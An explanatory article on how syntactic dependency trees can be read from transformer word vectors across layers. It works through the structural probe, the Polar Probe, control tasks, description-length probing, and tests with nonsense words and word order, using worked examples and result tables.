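# How syntactic tree structure builds up across transformer layers and fades before next-word prediction

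## Sentence trees and transformer layers

Nearly all current language models, including GPT, Llama and BERT, are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers, revises these lists in a stack of layers, and uses the last layer's numbers to predict a word. Researchers can train a small model to recover much of a sentence's grammatical tree, the structure that ties a verb to its subject and a noun to its modifiers, from the numbers in between. Recovery usually improves from the first layers to the middle ones, then declines towards the output.

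Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on what these models learn about syntax. Among 56 studies that report which layer gave the best readout, the middle layers come up most often. The studies typically describe those layers as stronger on syntax, not as the only layers that encode it, and they draw the line between middle and upper layers in different places. The rise and fall across layers was found in trees read off the vectors of individual words. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, instead compared whole sentences that share a syntactic pattern, and found that their internal representations were highly similar from the initial layers on, at a roughly constant level.

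### Heads, dependents and distance

In a dependency tree, every link joins two words, a head and a dependent. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the head as the central organizing word and the dependent as a kind of modifier. Every word has exactly one head except the root, usually the main verb, which has none.

The sentence "The cats in cities chase the mice" comes from Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, who use it to show that words can belong together without standing together. Its tree looks like this:

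| Word | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | cats | determiner |
| cats | chase | subject |
| in | cities | preposition |
| cities | cats | modifier of a noun |
| chase | none | root |
| the | mice | determiner |
| mice | chase | object |

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Cats" and "chase" are three words apart but only one link apart. "Cities" is next to "chase" but two links away, because the path goes through "cats". The longest path in the sentence, from "in" to the second "the", has five links.

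A tree has exactly one path between any two words, so the number of links between them is never ambiguous. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) defines this distance with a matrix A that has a 1 wherever two words share a link and a 0 everywhere else. The tree distance between two different words i and j is the smallest k for which the entry (i, j) of Aᵏ is above zero. For "cities" and "chase", the entry is 0 in A and 1 in A², because one two-step route connects them. The distance doesn't depend on the direction or type of the links, so "cats" and "chase" would be one link apart whichever of them was the head.

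A rule that joined each word to the next would draw six links in the example, and three of them would be right: "The" to "cats", "in" to "cities" and "the" to "mice". It would also wrongly link "cities" to "chase", as if the cities did the chasing. A claim to have found syntax inside a network therefore needs evidence beyond the links that this rule gets right. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) found that trained readouts tend to make the same mistake, because they are more likely to link words that are close together in a sentence.

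Tree distances also depend on the annotation scheme. The links above follow the standard that de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues (2021) describe in *Universal Dependencies*, which by then covered 104 languages. It makes content words the heads and attaches function words such as "in" and "the" to them. SUD, a variant that *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026) compares with it, makes the preposition the head of its noun. "In" then stands between "cats" and "cities", so "cities" is three links from "chase" instead of two, while "cats" is still one link away. The older trees used by Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* treat prepositions as SUD does. Scores from studies that use different conventions therefore can't be compared directly. Even within one scheme, some links are partly arbitrary. The Universal Dependencies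 guidelines, *Syntax*, describe some of theirs as convenient encodings that imply nothing about which word is really the head.

Phrase-structure trees, the main alternative to dependency trees, have nodes for groups of words as well as for single words. "The cats in cities" forms a noun phrase, "chase the mice" forms a verb phrase, and the two together form the sentence. Words appear only at the tips, so the path from "cats" to "chase" goes up through the noun phrase to the sentence node and down through the verb phrase. A dependency tree links the two words directly, but de Marneffe and colleagues acknowledge that their trees do not necessarily capture how words group inside a phrase. Dependency trees are also practical for studying transformers. Every node is a word, and researchers can get one vector per word from a transformer, so each node has a matching vector.

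### The sentence inside a transformer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A learned table gives each token a vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, and 4,096 in the larger GPT-J-6B. When a word has several tokens, researchers usually average their vectors into one. At this point the verb "chase" has the same table entry as the noun in "a wild goose chase". The model adds information about the word's position, but none yet about its neighbours.

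A layer then changes the vectors in two steps. In the attention step, each position gathers information from other positions: the layer computes a weight for every word that the position may draw on, and mixes information from those words accordingly. The feed-forward step runs each position's vector through a small network on its own. Both steps add their output to the vector that was already there, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. Write xᵢ for the vector at position i, and leave out the normalisation that rescales the numbers along the way. A layer of GPT-2, in a simplified form of the formulas that Vigneaux and colleagues give, then computes

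yᵢ = xᵢ + A(x₁, …, xᵢ)

zᵢ = yᵢ + F(yᵢ)

where A is now the attention step, F is the feed-forward step, and zᵢ goes on to the next layer. Only position i appears in the second line. Whatever the vector for "chase" holds about "cats" must therefore have come in through attention, in this layer or an earlier one.

After the last layer, a linear map called the output matrix turns the vector at a position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

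The type of model determines which word those probabilities are for. A left-to-right model such as GPT or Llama predicts the next word, so it must predict "chase" from the vector at "cities". Attention in the first formula covers only the words up to xᵢ, so the vector for "cats" receives no information from "chase", which comes later. Any trace of the link between the two words must therefore be in the vectors for "chase" or the words after it. Masked models such as BERT learn by filling in words hidden during training. Their attention covers the whole sentence, x₁ to xₙ, so when "chase" is hidden, the vector at its position can use information from both "The cats in cities" and "the mice".

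Access to context on both sides of a word seems to help models represent syntax trees, though the evidence is confounded. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) measured the share of syntactic links that their readout recovered with the right direction and grammatical type. BERT-large reached 70.2% at its best layer, against 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B, both left-to-right models with about twenty times as many parameters. But the models also differ in their training text and many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the difference in attention causes the gap.

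In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 59% of the studies look only at masked models, 28% look only at left-to-right models, and 13% compare the two. Much of what researchers know about syntax near the output therefore comes from models that fill gaps in a sentence rather than continue it.

### Reading the tree layer by layer

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property, here the tree, from the frozen vectors at one layer of a larger model. If the probe does well on new sentences, the property can be read from that layer, but the larger model may not use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. The best-known probe for trees, the structural probe, is a linear map that makes squared distances between word vectors approximate tree distances. Researchers train a separate probe at each layer and plot the scores from the first layer to the last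 to get a curve called the layer profile.

The correct trees come from treebanks, collections of sentences with a parse attached. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) used a corpus of 16,622 English sentences from blogs, emails, reviews and the like, which people had annotated by hand. Vigneaux and colleagues used newspaper text, with dependency trees that a program had derived from phrase-structure ones. Between them they located the peak in nine models, seven of which learned by predicting words in ordinary text:

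| Model | Type | Layers | Layer with the best score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | masked | 12 | 8 | Vigneaux and colleagues |
| ModernBERT-base | masked | 22 | 15 | Vigneaux and colleagues |
| BERT-large | masked | 24 | 16 | Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | left-to-right | 12 | 8 | Vigneaux and colleagues |
| GPT-J-6B | left-to-right | 28 | 8 | Vigneaux and colleagues |
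| Llama-2-7B | left-to-right | 32 | 16 | Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) |
| Mistral-7B | left-to-right | 32 | 16 | Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) |

The two groups used different probes and different trees, so only the position of each peak is worth comparing. In six of these seven models, the peak lies between half and roughly two thirds of the way up the layers. In GPT-J, it lies less than a third of the way up. Vigneaux and colleagues also probed two other models, DeBERTa-v3-base, which was trained to spot words that had been swapped in, and a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words shuffled. Both peak a little higher, at layer 9 of 12. None of the nine models peaks at its last layer, which feeds the output matrix.

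A model develops a syntactic tree, or at least something that a linear map can turn into one, by learning to predict words, even though its training objective makes no reference to trees. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) found most syntactic information in BERT's middle layers but no such pattern in an untrained BERT. When Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) trained their probe on a randomly initialised model, it distinguished types of grammatical link no better than chance, scoring 50%, compared with an average of 95% on trained models.

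Sentence structure might help a model predict the next word. The verb has to be "chase" after "The cats in cities" but "chases" after "The cat in cities", although the neighbouring noun is the same. A model that tracks the subject will therefore predict verbs better than one that relies on the nearest noun. If the tree helps to choose the verb, one would expect probes to recover it best just before the model makes that choice, but they do worse there. This decline is also surprising because each layer adds to the vector in the residual stream rather than replacing it, so whatever the middle layers wrote should survive unless later additions cancel or obscure it.

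Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, surveyed the first wave of such studies and conjectured that the final layers are less syntactic because they mostly hold information specific to the training task. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports a similar division in transformers trained on data with a built-in tree structure, with the middle layers encoding the most abstract information and the second half of the network progressively refining the token prediction. This division is consistent with the rise and fall of syntactic structure across layers, but it doesn't explain what happens to the tree on the way to the output or whether the prediction needs the whole tree.

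## How distances between word vectors can encode a tree

A dependency tree consists of links between words, but a transformer layer holds only one vector per word. If the layer stores a tree, the tree must be encoded in how the vectors relate to one another. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested a simple version of this idea, that words close together in the tree have vectors that are close together in space once a linear map has filtered out other information.

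The distances between words in a tree determine its shape. "The cats in cities chase the mice" has seven words and therefore 21 pairs of words, six of which are one link apart. Anyone who knows the 21 tree distances can draw the tree by joining those six pairs. Matching all 21 distances is stricter than marking which words belong together, because words at opposite ends of the sentence must also be the right distance apart.

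### Why the distance is squared

Straight-line distance can't reproduce this tree. "Cats" has three neighbours, "The", "cities" and "chase", each one link from "cats" and two links from the other two. If "The" and "cities" are 2 apart and "cats" is 1 from both, then "cats" must lie halfway between them on a straight line. By the same reasoning, "cats" lies halfway between "The" and "chase". "Cities" and "chase" would then occupy the same point, although they should be 2 apart. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) uses this argument to show that straight-line distance works only for chains, which are trees without branching.

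Hewitt and Manning had already found in practice that the square of the distance fits trees much better, and they left the reason as an open question. Coenen and colleagues answered it with a construction that is exact for any tree. Give each link its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Put the root at zero, and put every other word at the position of its head plus the vector of the link between them. For the example sentence, the result is:

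| Word | Head | Vector of the link | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| chase | none | none | 0 |
| cats | chase | e₁ | e₁ |
| The | cats | e₂ | e₁ + e₂ |
| cities | cats | e₃ | e₁ + e₃ |
| in | cities | e₄ | e₁ + e₃ + e₄ |
| mice | chase | e₅ | e₅ |
| the | mice | e₆ | e₅ + e₆ |

The difference between "in" and "mice" is e₁ + e₃ + e₄ − e₅. Because the four vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives a squared length of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The path from "in" to "mice" through "cities", "cats" and "chase" also has four links.

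The same calculation works for every pair of words. Each word's position is the sum of the links between it and the root. Subtracting one position from another cancels the links that both words share and leaves the links on the path between them. Each of these links has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, so the squared distance between the words equals the number of links on the path. The unsquared distance is too short because a straight line cuts across the path's corners.

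Coenen and colleagues prove that no exponent below 2 works for every tree, because any such exponent fails when enough branches meet at one point. Suppose that distance raised to the power 1.5 had to equal tree distance. Two dependents of the same head would then have to be about 105 degrees apart as seen from the head. No space, however many dimensions it has, contains five directions with that angle between every pair, so a verb with five dependents would have no valid layout. If squared distance equals tree distance instead, the required angle is 90 degrees, and each new dependent needs only one more dimension.

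A sentence of n words needs n − 1 perpendicular directions, far fewer than the 768 or 1,024 dimensions of a BERT vector. The directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, and random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are. If each link were a random vector with an average squared length of 1 in 1,024 dimensions, two words four links apart would have a squared distance of 4, give or take about 0.2. Coenen and colleagues point out that such a layout needs only local information. Each word's position depends on its head's position and one random step, so no part of the network would have to compute the whole tree at once.

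### From vectors to a scored tree

The construction shows that vectors can hold a tree, and a probe tests whether a model's vectors do. In a real model they also hold word meaning, position and much else, all of which affects the distance between them. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe therefore passes them through a matrix B before measuring. Write xᵢ for the vector of word i at the chosen layer. The probe's distance between words i and j is

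q(i, j) = ‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Training adjusts B so that q comes as close as possible to the tree distance d in a treebank. For a sentence of n words, the error is

(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − q(i, j)|

with the sum running over all pairs of words. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. The same B has to serve every sentence. Hewitt and Manning could have used a deep network instead, and they expected that one would recover trees more accurately. They kept to a linear map because it tests a definite claim, that tree distance is a property of the space in which the vectors lie.

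The number of rows in B limits how many dimensions the probe can use. In the tested models, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, so the part of the tree that the probe can recover takes up a small fraction of the word vector space.

Predicted distances are never exactly 1 or 2, so a further step has to turn them into a tree. Hewitt and Manning use the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the word pairs from closest to farthest, linking each pair unless earlier links already connect it. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the resulting links that are correct.

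Suppose a probe puts "cities" at 0.9 from "chase" and 1.0 from "cats", but puts "cats" at 1.3 from "chase", with all other distances correct. The procedure links "cities" to "chase" and later to "cats". It then skips the true link between "cats" and "chase" because the two words are already connected through "cities". A tree over seven words always has six links, so each wrong link replaces a right one. This tree has five of the six true links, a UUAS of 83%.

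UUAS depends only on the order of the predicted distances. Doubling every distance would leave the tree and the score unchanged. Hewitt and Manning therefore also report how well the predicted distances rank, for each word, the other words of the sentence from nearest to farthest. This measure includes pairs that are several links apart.

A UUAS also needs a baseline for comparison. Joining each word to the next gets three of the six links right in the example (50%) and scores 48.9% on the newspaper sentences that Hewitt and Manning used.

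### The first results

Hewitt and Manning probed BERT-base, BERT-large and ELMo, an older model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. They developed the idea while studying ELMo and applied it to BERT unchanged. Their trees came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed *Wall Street Journal* text. They used an older annotation scheme that, like SUD, places a preposition between the two nouns it connects in the tree.

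| What the distances come from | UUAS (%) | Rank correlation with tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors averaged with their neighbours | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
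| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The untrained recurrent layer is the most informative comparison because it mixes information between words and has as much capacity as ELMo's first layer, but its weights are random. The probe reaches 59.8% on it, mostly by departing in simple ways from the rule that joins neighbouring words. It scores 17 points higher on ELMo's trained layer, and the probe alone can't account for that gain. Vectors without context do worse than the neighbour rule because they contain no information about word order.

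In BERT-large, layer 15 has the best UUAS and layer 16 has the best rank correlation. This one-layer difference hardly matters for the overall rise and fall, but it shows that a peak's position depends partly on the measure. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, found a similar mismatch when they measured how two types of clause changed the distance between a question word and a later subject. The two effects peaked at different layers in all 13 of their models.

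All 13 models are left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Chen and Chin trained a 64-dimensional structural probe for each layer of each model, using web text annotated in Universal Dependencies.

The distances in a real model also differ from the ideal in systematic ways. When Coenen and colleagues applied the structural probe to layer 16 of BERT-large, the average squared length of a link, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 across grammatical relations. Links to verb particles, such as "up" in "give up", were among the shortest, and links to passive auxiliaries were among the longest. Prepositions were often closer than expected to words they relate to. Vigneaux and colleagues also found that the probe's accuracy varies widely between relations and is lower for those whose heads have more varied vectors.

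Chen and Chin found differences even within one relation. They compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". The pronoun and the second verb are one link apart in all three. But in every model, and at most layers, the probe put them farther apart in the second question than in the first, and closer together in the third. Chen and Chin attribute this to clause boundaries that Universal Dependencies does not mark. The reported effects are modest, roughly 5% to 20% of the baseline distance, but a probe trained on one kind of tree evidently picks up structure that isn't in that tree. The gap between its distances and whole numbers therefore can't all be noise.

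### Direction and type as angles

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same tree distances between the same words. A perfect structural probe would give identical results for both, even though who chases whom is reversed.

Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. This probe uses another matrix, trained so that the squared length of each word's transformed vector approximates its depth. In the cities example, the ideal values are 0 for "chase", 1 for "cats" and "mice", and 3 for "in". Depth adds the direction of each link, which is missing from the distances, since the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. At layer 16 of BERT-large, the word with the smallest predicted depth was the true root in 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the untrained recurrent layer. Depth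 still doesn't distinguish a subject from an object, since "cats" and "mice" are equally deep.

The Polar Probe, which Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) introduced, gets both direction and type from angles. Its starting point is that distances leave angles free: the whole layout in the table above could be rotated differently for every sentence and the structural probe would give the same result. A model might therefore use the direction from one word to another to encode their relation. For each pair of linked words, take the difference between their vectors, s = xᵢ − xⱼ. The probe should make these differences parallel when two links have the same type, such as subject, and perpendicular when the types differ. The angular part of its loss is the average, over pairs of links s and s′, of

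(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two transformed differences, and t is 1 for links of the same type and 0 otherwise. The full loss is the structural probe's loss plus ten times this term, and a single matrix B has to keep both low.

To classify a new link, the probe compares the link's difference vector with the average vector for each type and picks the type whose average is most nearly parallel, whether the two vectors point the same way or opposite ways. The sign of their cosine then shows which word is the head. If the difference between "chase" and "cats" points along the average for subjects, "chase" is the head, and if it points the opposite way, "cats" is.

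The two parts of the loss conflict because the exact layout needs every link in a sentence to be perpendicular to every other. The example has two determiner links, e₂ and e₆. If both became the same vector, the squared distance between "The" and "the" would fall from 4 to 2. The spanning tree would stay the same, since all linked words would still be 1 apart and all others at least 2. If a noun had two adjectives, however, both adjectives would land on the same point, and the procedure would link them to each other. Diego-Simón and colleagues nevertheless found that the Polar Probe recovers undirected links in Llama-2-7B about as well as the structural probe does.

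They used the AUC to measure how well angles separate the types. Here, the AUC is the chance that the cosine between two links of the same type is higher than the cosine between two links of different types. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Vectors compared | AUC for link type |
|---|---|
| After the Polar Probe | 95% |
| Without any probe | 80% |
| After the structural probe | 74% |
| After a Polar Probe trained on a randomly initialised model | 50% |

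The raw vectors do better than one might expect. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is because words of the same class cluster together, so the step from a noun to a verb already has a typical direction. The structural probe does worse than the raw vectors because it is trained only to match distances, not to preserve directions.

The labelled attachment score (LAS) counts a link only if the probe finds it and gets its direction and type right. The scores of roughly 60% to 70% given earlier for BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B are the Polar Probe's LAS at layer 16. Across the layers of Llama-2-7B, the Polar Probe's LAS was nearly twice that of the structural probe. The Polar Probe again worked best with about 128 dimensions, so the extra information about type doesn't seem to need more dimensions.

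Diego-Simón and colleagues also checked whether a clause keeps its layout when another clause interrupts it. They used sentences such as "The book that the boy reads fascinates my teacher" and "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional plot of the probe's output, the words of the main clause stay in almost the same places. This suggests that the probe's output depends on a word's grammatical role rather than its position in the sentence, although reducing 128 dimensions to two can hide a lot.

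### What earlier words cannot show

In a left-to-right model such as Llama, the stability of that layout is partly guaranteed. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the vectors for "The book" are the same whatever follows, and only those for "fascinates my teacher" can shift when the middle of the sentence changes. Diego-Simón and colleagues describe the vectors of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B as depending on the whole sequence, but only the last vector does. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a 2019 essay explaining Hewitt and Manning's method, mentions in a footnote that true language models may be restricted to the beginnings of sentences, then sets the difference aside.

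The restriction limits how accurate a probe's distances can be. In "The dogs know the cats", "cats" is the object of "know" and one link away from it. In "The dogs know the cats left", "cats" is the subject of "left", which depends on "know", so "know" and "cats" are two links apart. A left-to-right model computes the vectors for "know" and "cats" before it reaches "left", so each vector is the same in both sentences. A probe that uses only these two vectors must give the same distance for both sentences, so at least one distance will be wrong.

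The tree can still be correct if the vector for the later word compensates for this. Suppose the probe puts "know" and "cats" at a squared distance of 1, which is correct for the first sentence. In the second, the vector for "left" could lie halfway between them. Its squared distance to each would be 0.25, so the minimum spanning tree would link "left" to both words but not link "know" to "cats". Both links would count as correct under UUAS, even though the distances are far from the true ones. A masked model such as BERT has an easier task because it can use the whole sentence to adjust all three vectors.

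The later word of a pair has to encode the relation between them, so in "The cats in cities chase the mice" the vector for "chase" must take a position that fits the one "cats" already has. The exact construction works in the opposite order, placing the root first and then adding its dependents. This difference alone isn't a problem, because the distance between two words is the same whichever word one starts from.

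The order matters for prediction. Llama predicts "chase" from the vector at "cities", when the sentence so far has only three links: "The" to "cats", "cities" to "cats", and "in" to "cities". The link between "cats" and "chase" first becomes readable at "chase", where the final layers predict the next word, "the". A layer profile computed on complete sentences mixes vectors from all these positions. If that subject link fades in the upper layers at "chase", it fades while the model is predicting "the", after it has already predicted the verb.

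## What a probe's score shows and what it leaves open

At the best layer of BERT-base, a structural probe recovers about four fifths of the links in a sentence's syntactic tree. This score shows that the layer represents the tree, and that layers with lower scores represent less of it, only if three assumptions hold. The score must come from the vectors, not from what the probe learned in training. The probe must be reading grammar in the vectors, not the meaning or order of the words. And a higher score at one layer than at another must mean that the layer contains more of the tree. Researchers have objected to all three assumptions, and the third is false as stated.

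### When the probe learns the task itself

With enough capacity and enough parsed sentences, a probe could itself become a parser. It would learn to build trees from words and use the vectors only to identify the words in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this risk by training the same probe on a second task whose answers have nothing to do with language.

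The control task for dependency links randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: link it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Each word keeps its rule in every sentence. If "cats" gets "first" and "chase" gets "last", then in "The cats in cities chase the mice" the correct answer is "The" for "cats" and "mice" for "chase". Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can solve it only by recognising each word and memorising its rule. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

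Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, the older recurrent model, with two probes that predicted the head of each word. One was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The other was a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words as xⱼᵀAxᵢ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the words' vectors and A is a trained matrix. The bilinear probe is closely related to the structural probe, whose squared distance expands into products of the same kind.

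| Vectors | Bilinear probe: real task | Bilinear probe: control task | Selectivity | Selectivity of the small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 79.9% | 84.2% | −4.3 | −9.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 89.7% | 83.0% | 6.7 | −1.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 84.5% | 78.3% | 6.2 | 1.4 |

The small network found more of the true heads in layer 1 than the bilinear probe did (92.5%), but it did even better on the random rules. Its extra accuracy is therefore poor evidence of extra syntax in the vectors. Even the bilinear probe can memorise a lot, though its selectivity rose from about 7 to about 17 when Hewitt and Liang randomly blanked out part of its input during training.

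A probe's accuracy on real links could fall from one layer to the next at least partly because the probe can less easily tell which word a vector stands for, rather than because syntax is lost. From layer 1 to layer 2, the bilinear probe's accuracy on real links falls by 5.2 points, but its accuracy on the random rules falls by 4.7 points, so the words themselves have become harder to recognise. With the small network, accuracy on real links also falls, while selectivity rises.

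*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity because the control task's answers depend on word identity, which the vectors contain. The paper tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although another of the paper's tests had pointed the opposite way. Low selectivity may therefore come from vectors that preserve word identity well rather than from an overpowered probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes only that when selectivity is low, one can't tell whether the probe exploited spurious features.

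Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the correct labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits, so labels that the probe predicts confidently cost almost nothing. Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, however. In the version called online coding, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. Both of them train a probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

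L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pₛ(block s + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pₛ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to s. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well makes the early blocks expensive.

Voita and Titov applied this to identifying the type of link between two given words, again with ELMo. They compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word embeddings. Sending the roughly 200,000 labels without a probe would take about 1,120 kilobits.

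| Vectors | Accuracy | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors before any context | 80.9% | 175 |
| Trained model, layer 1 | 94.0% | 74 |
| Trained model, layer 2 | 92.8% | 82 |
| Random weights, layer 1 | 90.3% | 106 |
| Random weights, layer 2 | 90.4% | 106 |

At layer 1, the trained model leads by less than four points in accuracy, but the random model's code is 43% longer. Code length also differs between the two trained layers but not between the two random ones. In this small case at least, mixing words together with random weights produces no differences between layers beyond the first step up from the embeddings, but training does.

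Vigneaux and colleagues used a harder baseline than random weights, the version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. That model was trained extensively on real vocabulary but couldn't learn word order from it. Its best UUAS was 9.3%, against 81.5% for BERT-base. A tree drawn at random over n words gets 2/n of the links right on average, or about 9% in a sentence of 22 words, so the probe recovered essentially nothing. Its scores varied only between 8.4% and 9.3% across layers, so the peak at layer 9 isn't meaningful. A structural probe evidently can't build trees from arbitrary vectors, even when trained on the whole treebank.

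### Word meaning

A probe could link "cats" to "chase" simply because the two words tend to occur together. To remove this cue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English, then tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Function words and grammatical endings stayed. The example sentence might become "The drabes in plonts smeek the glorfs", in which an English speaker can still find the verb and its subject. A probe that relies only on syntax should do as well on this sentence as on the original, because the tree is the same.

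None of the probes did. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa with two kinds of probe. One was a variant of the structural probe that learns the same distances but is trained to produce correct spanning trees instead of correct distances. This variant lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average, but BERT still led a baseline of context-free word vectors with position information by 20.4 points.

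The structural probe did worse. Its score measures how well its distances rank the word pairs, and the baseline ignores the words and always gives the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's score fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 from joining each word to its neighbour.

A fixed tree is such a strong baseline partly because there are so few possible undirected, unlabelled trees. A five-word sentence has only 125, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 relation types that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell count raises the number to just over a billion, so it is harder to reach a labelled score such as the Polar Probe's by guessing a typical shape.

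Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, where meaning gives clues to structure, and may have learned to rely on those clues even where the vectors also contained purely grammatical ones. A fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but the researchers had too few invented words to do that. The invented words were also new to the language models, so some of the drop in the probes' scores could come from the models handling those words poorly.

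Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) later eased this worry somewhat. They found that a probe's accuracy on a link between two words hardly depends on how predictable those words are in context, so the probe isn't simply picking out familiar word sequences. But this doesn't overturn the nonsense-word result, because an unexpected real word still has a meaning.

### Word order

Word order looks like the bigger problem. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural and Polar Probes at layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, then tested them on 80,000 generated sentences and on natural text. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb without introducing another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points, although the Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance.

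A link's depth in the tree also affects how well probes recover it. In natural text, the probes did no better than the models' raw vectors on links ten levels down. However, the distance between the linked words can matter more than depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the most deeply nested subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other. Probes recover such inner links better than the outer ones, although human readers would hardly find the inner links easier.

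When another noun comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", the Polar Probe tends to link the verb to both nouns and produces more wrong parses than right ones. It does worse when the two nouns agree in number, as "cats" and "cities" do. Language models tend to predict the verb form with more confidence in that case, so the probe's difficulties don't simply reflect the model's.

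Most links in the treebank join neighbouring words, so a probe trained on it will learn to expect them and may miss longer ones. The model could also store the tree along curved surfaces that a linear map distorts, or it could get the long links wrong itself. Diego-Simón and colleagues consider all three explanations possible, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between them. Over natural text as a whole, the probes still did far better than word distance or the raw vectors.

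Vigneaux and colleagues broke the score down by the 42 grammatical relations in their newspaper treebank. Passive auxiliaries and fixed expressions such as "up to" are among the easiest to recover. Adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", are among the hardest, even though they are about as common as passive auxiliaries. In BERT-base, three properties account for 74% of the variation between relations: the typical distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the heads. In their regression, doubling the typical distance lowers the score by about 17 percentage points.

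To measure diversity, they used a form of entropy that takes the similarity of words into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of a relation's heads that are the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity between the words x and y, from 0 to 1. If all the heads were near-synonyms, the inner sum would be close to 1 and H close to 0. If different heads had zero similarity, H would be the ordinary entropy. Each additional bit of H lowers recovery by about 8 points when the other two properties stay the same.

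A fully abstract representation of "object of a verb" would work equally well for every verb. The drop in accuracy with greater diversity suggests that the tree in the vectors isn't fully abstract, or at least that one linear map can't recover it equally well for all heads. The pattern is similar in all five models that Vigneaux and colleagues compared, including GPT-2 and GPT-J. It disappears in the model trained on shuffled sentences, so it isn't just a property of the treebank. Accuracy falls with distance throughout the models, but deeper layers recover more of the long links. Some of the rise in accuracy across layers must therefore come from these links.

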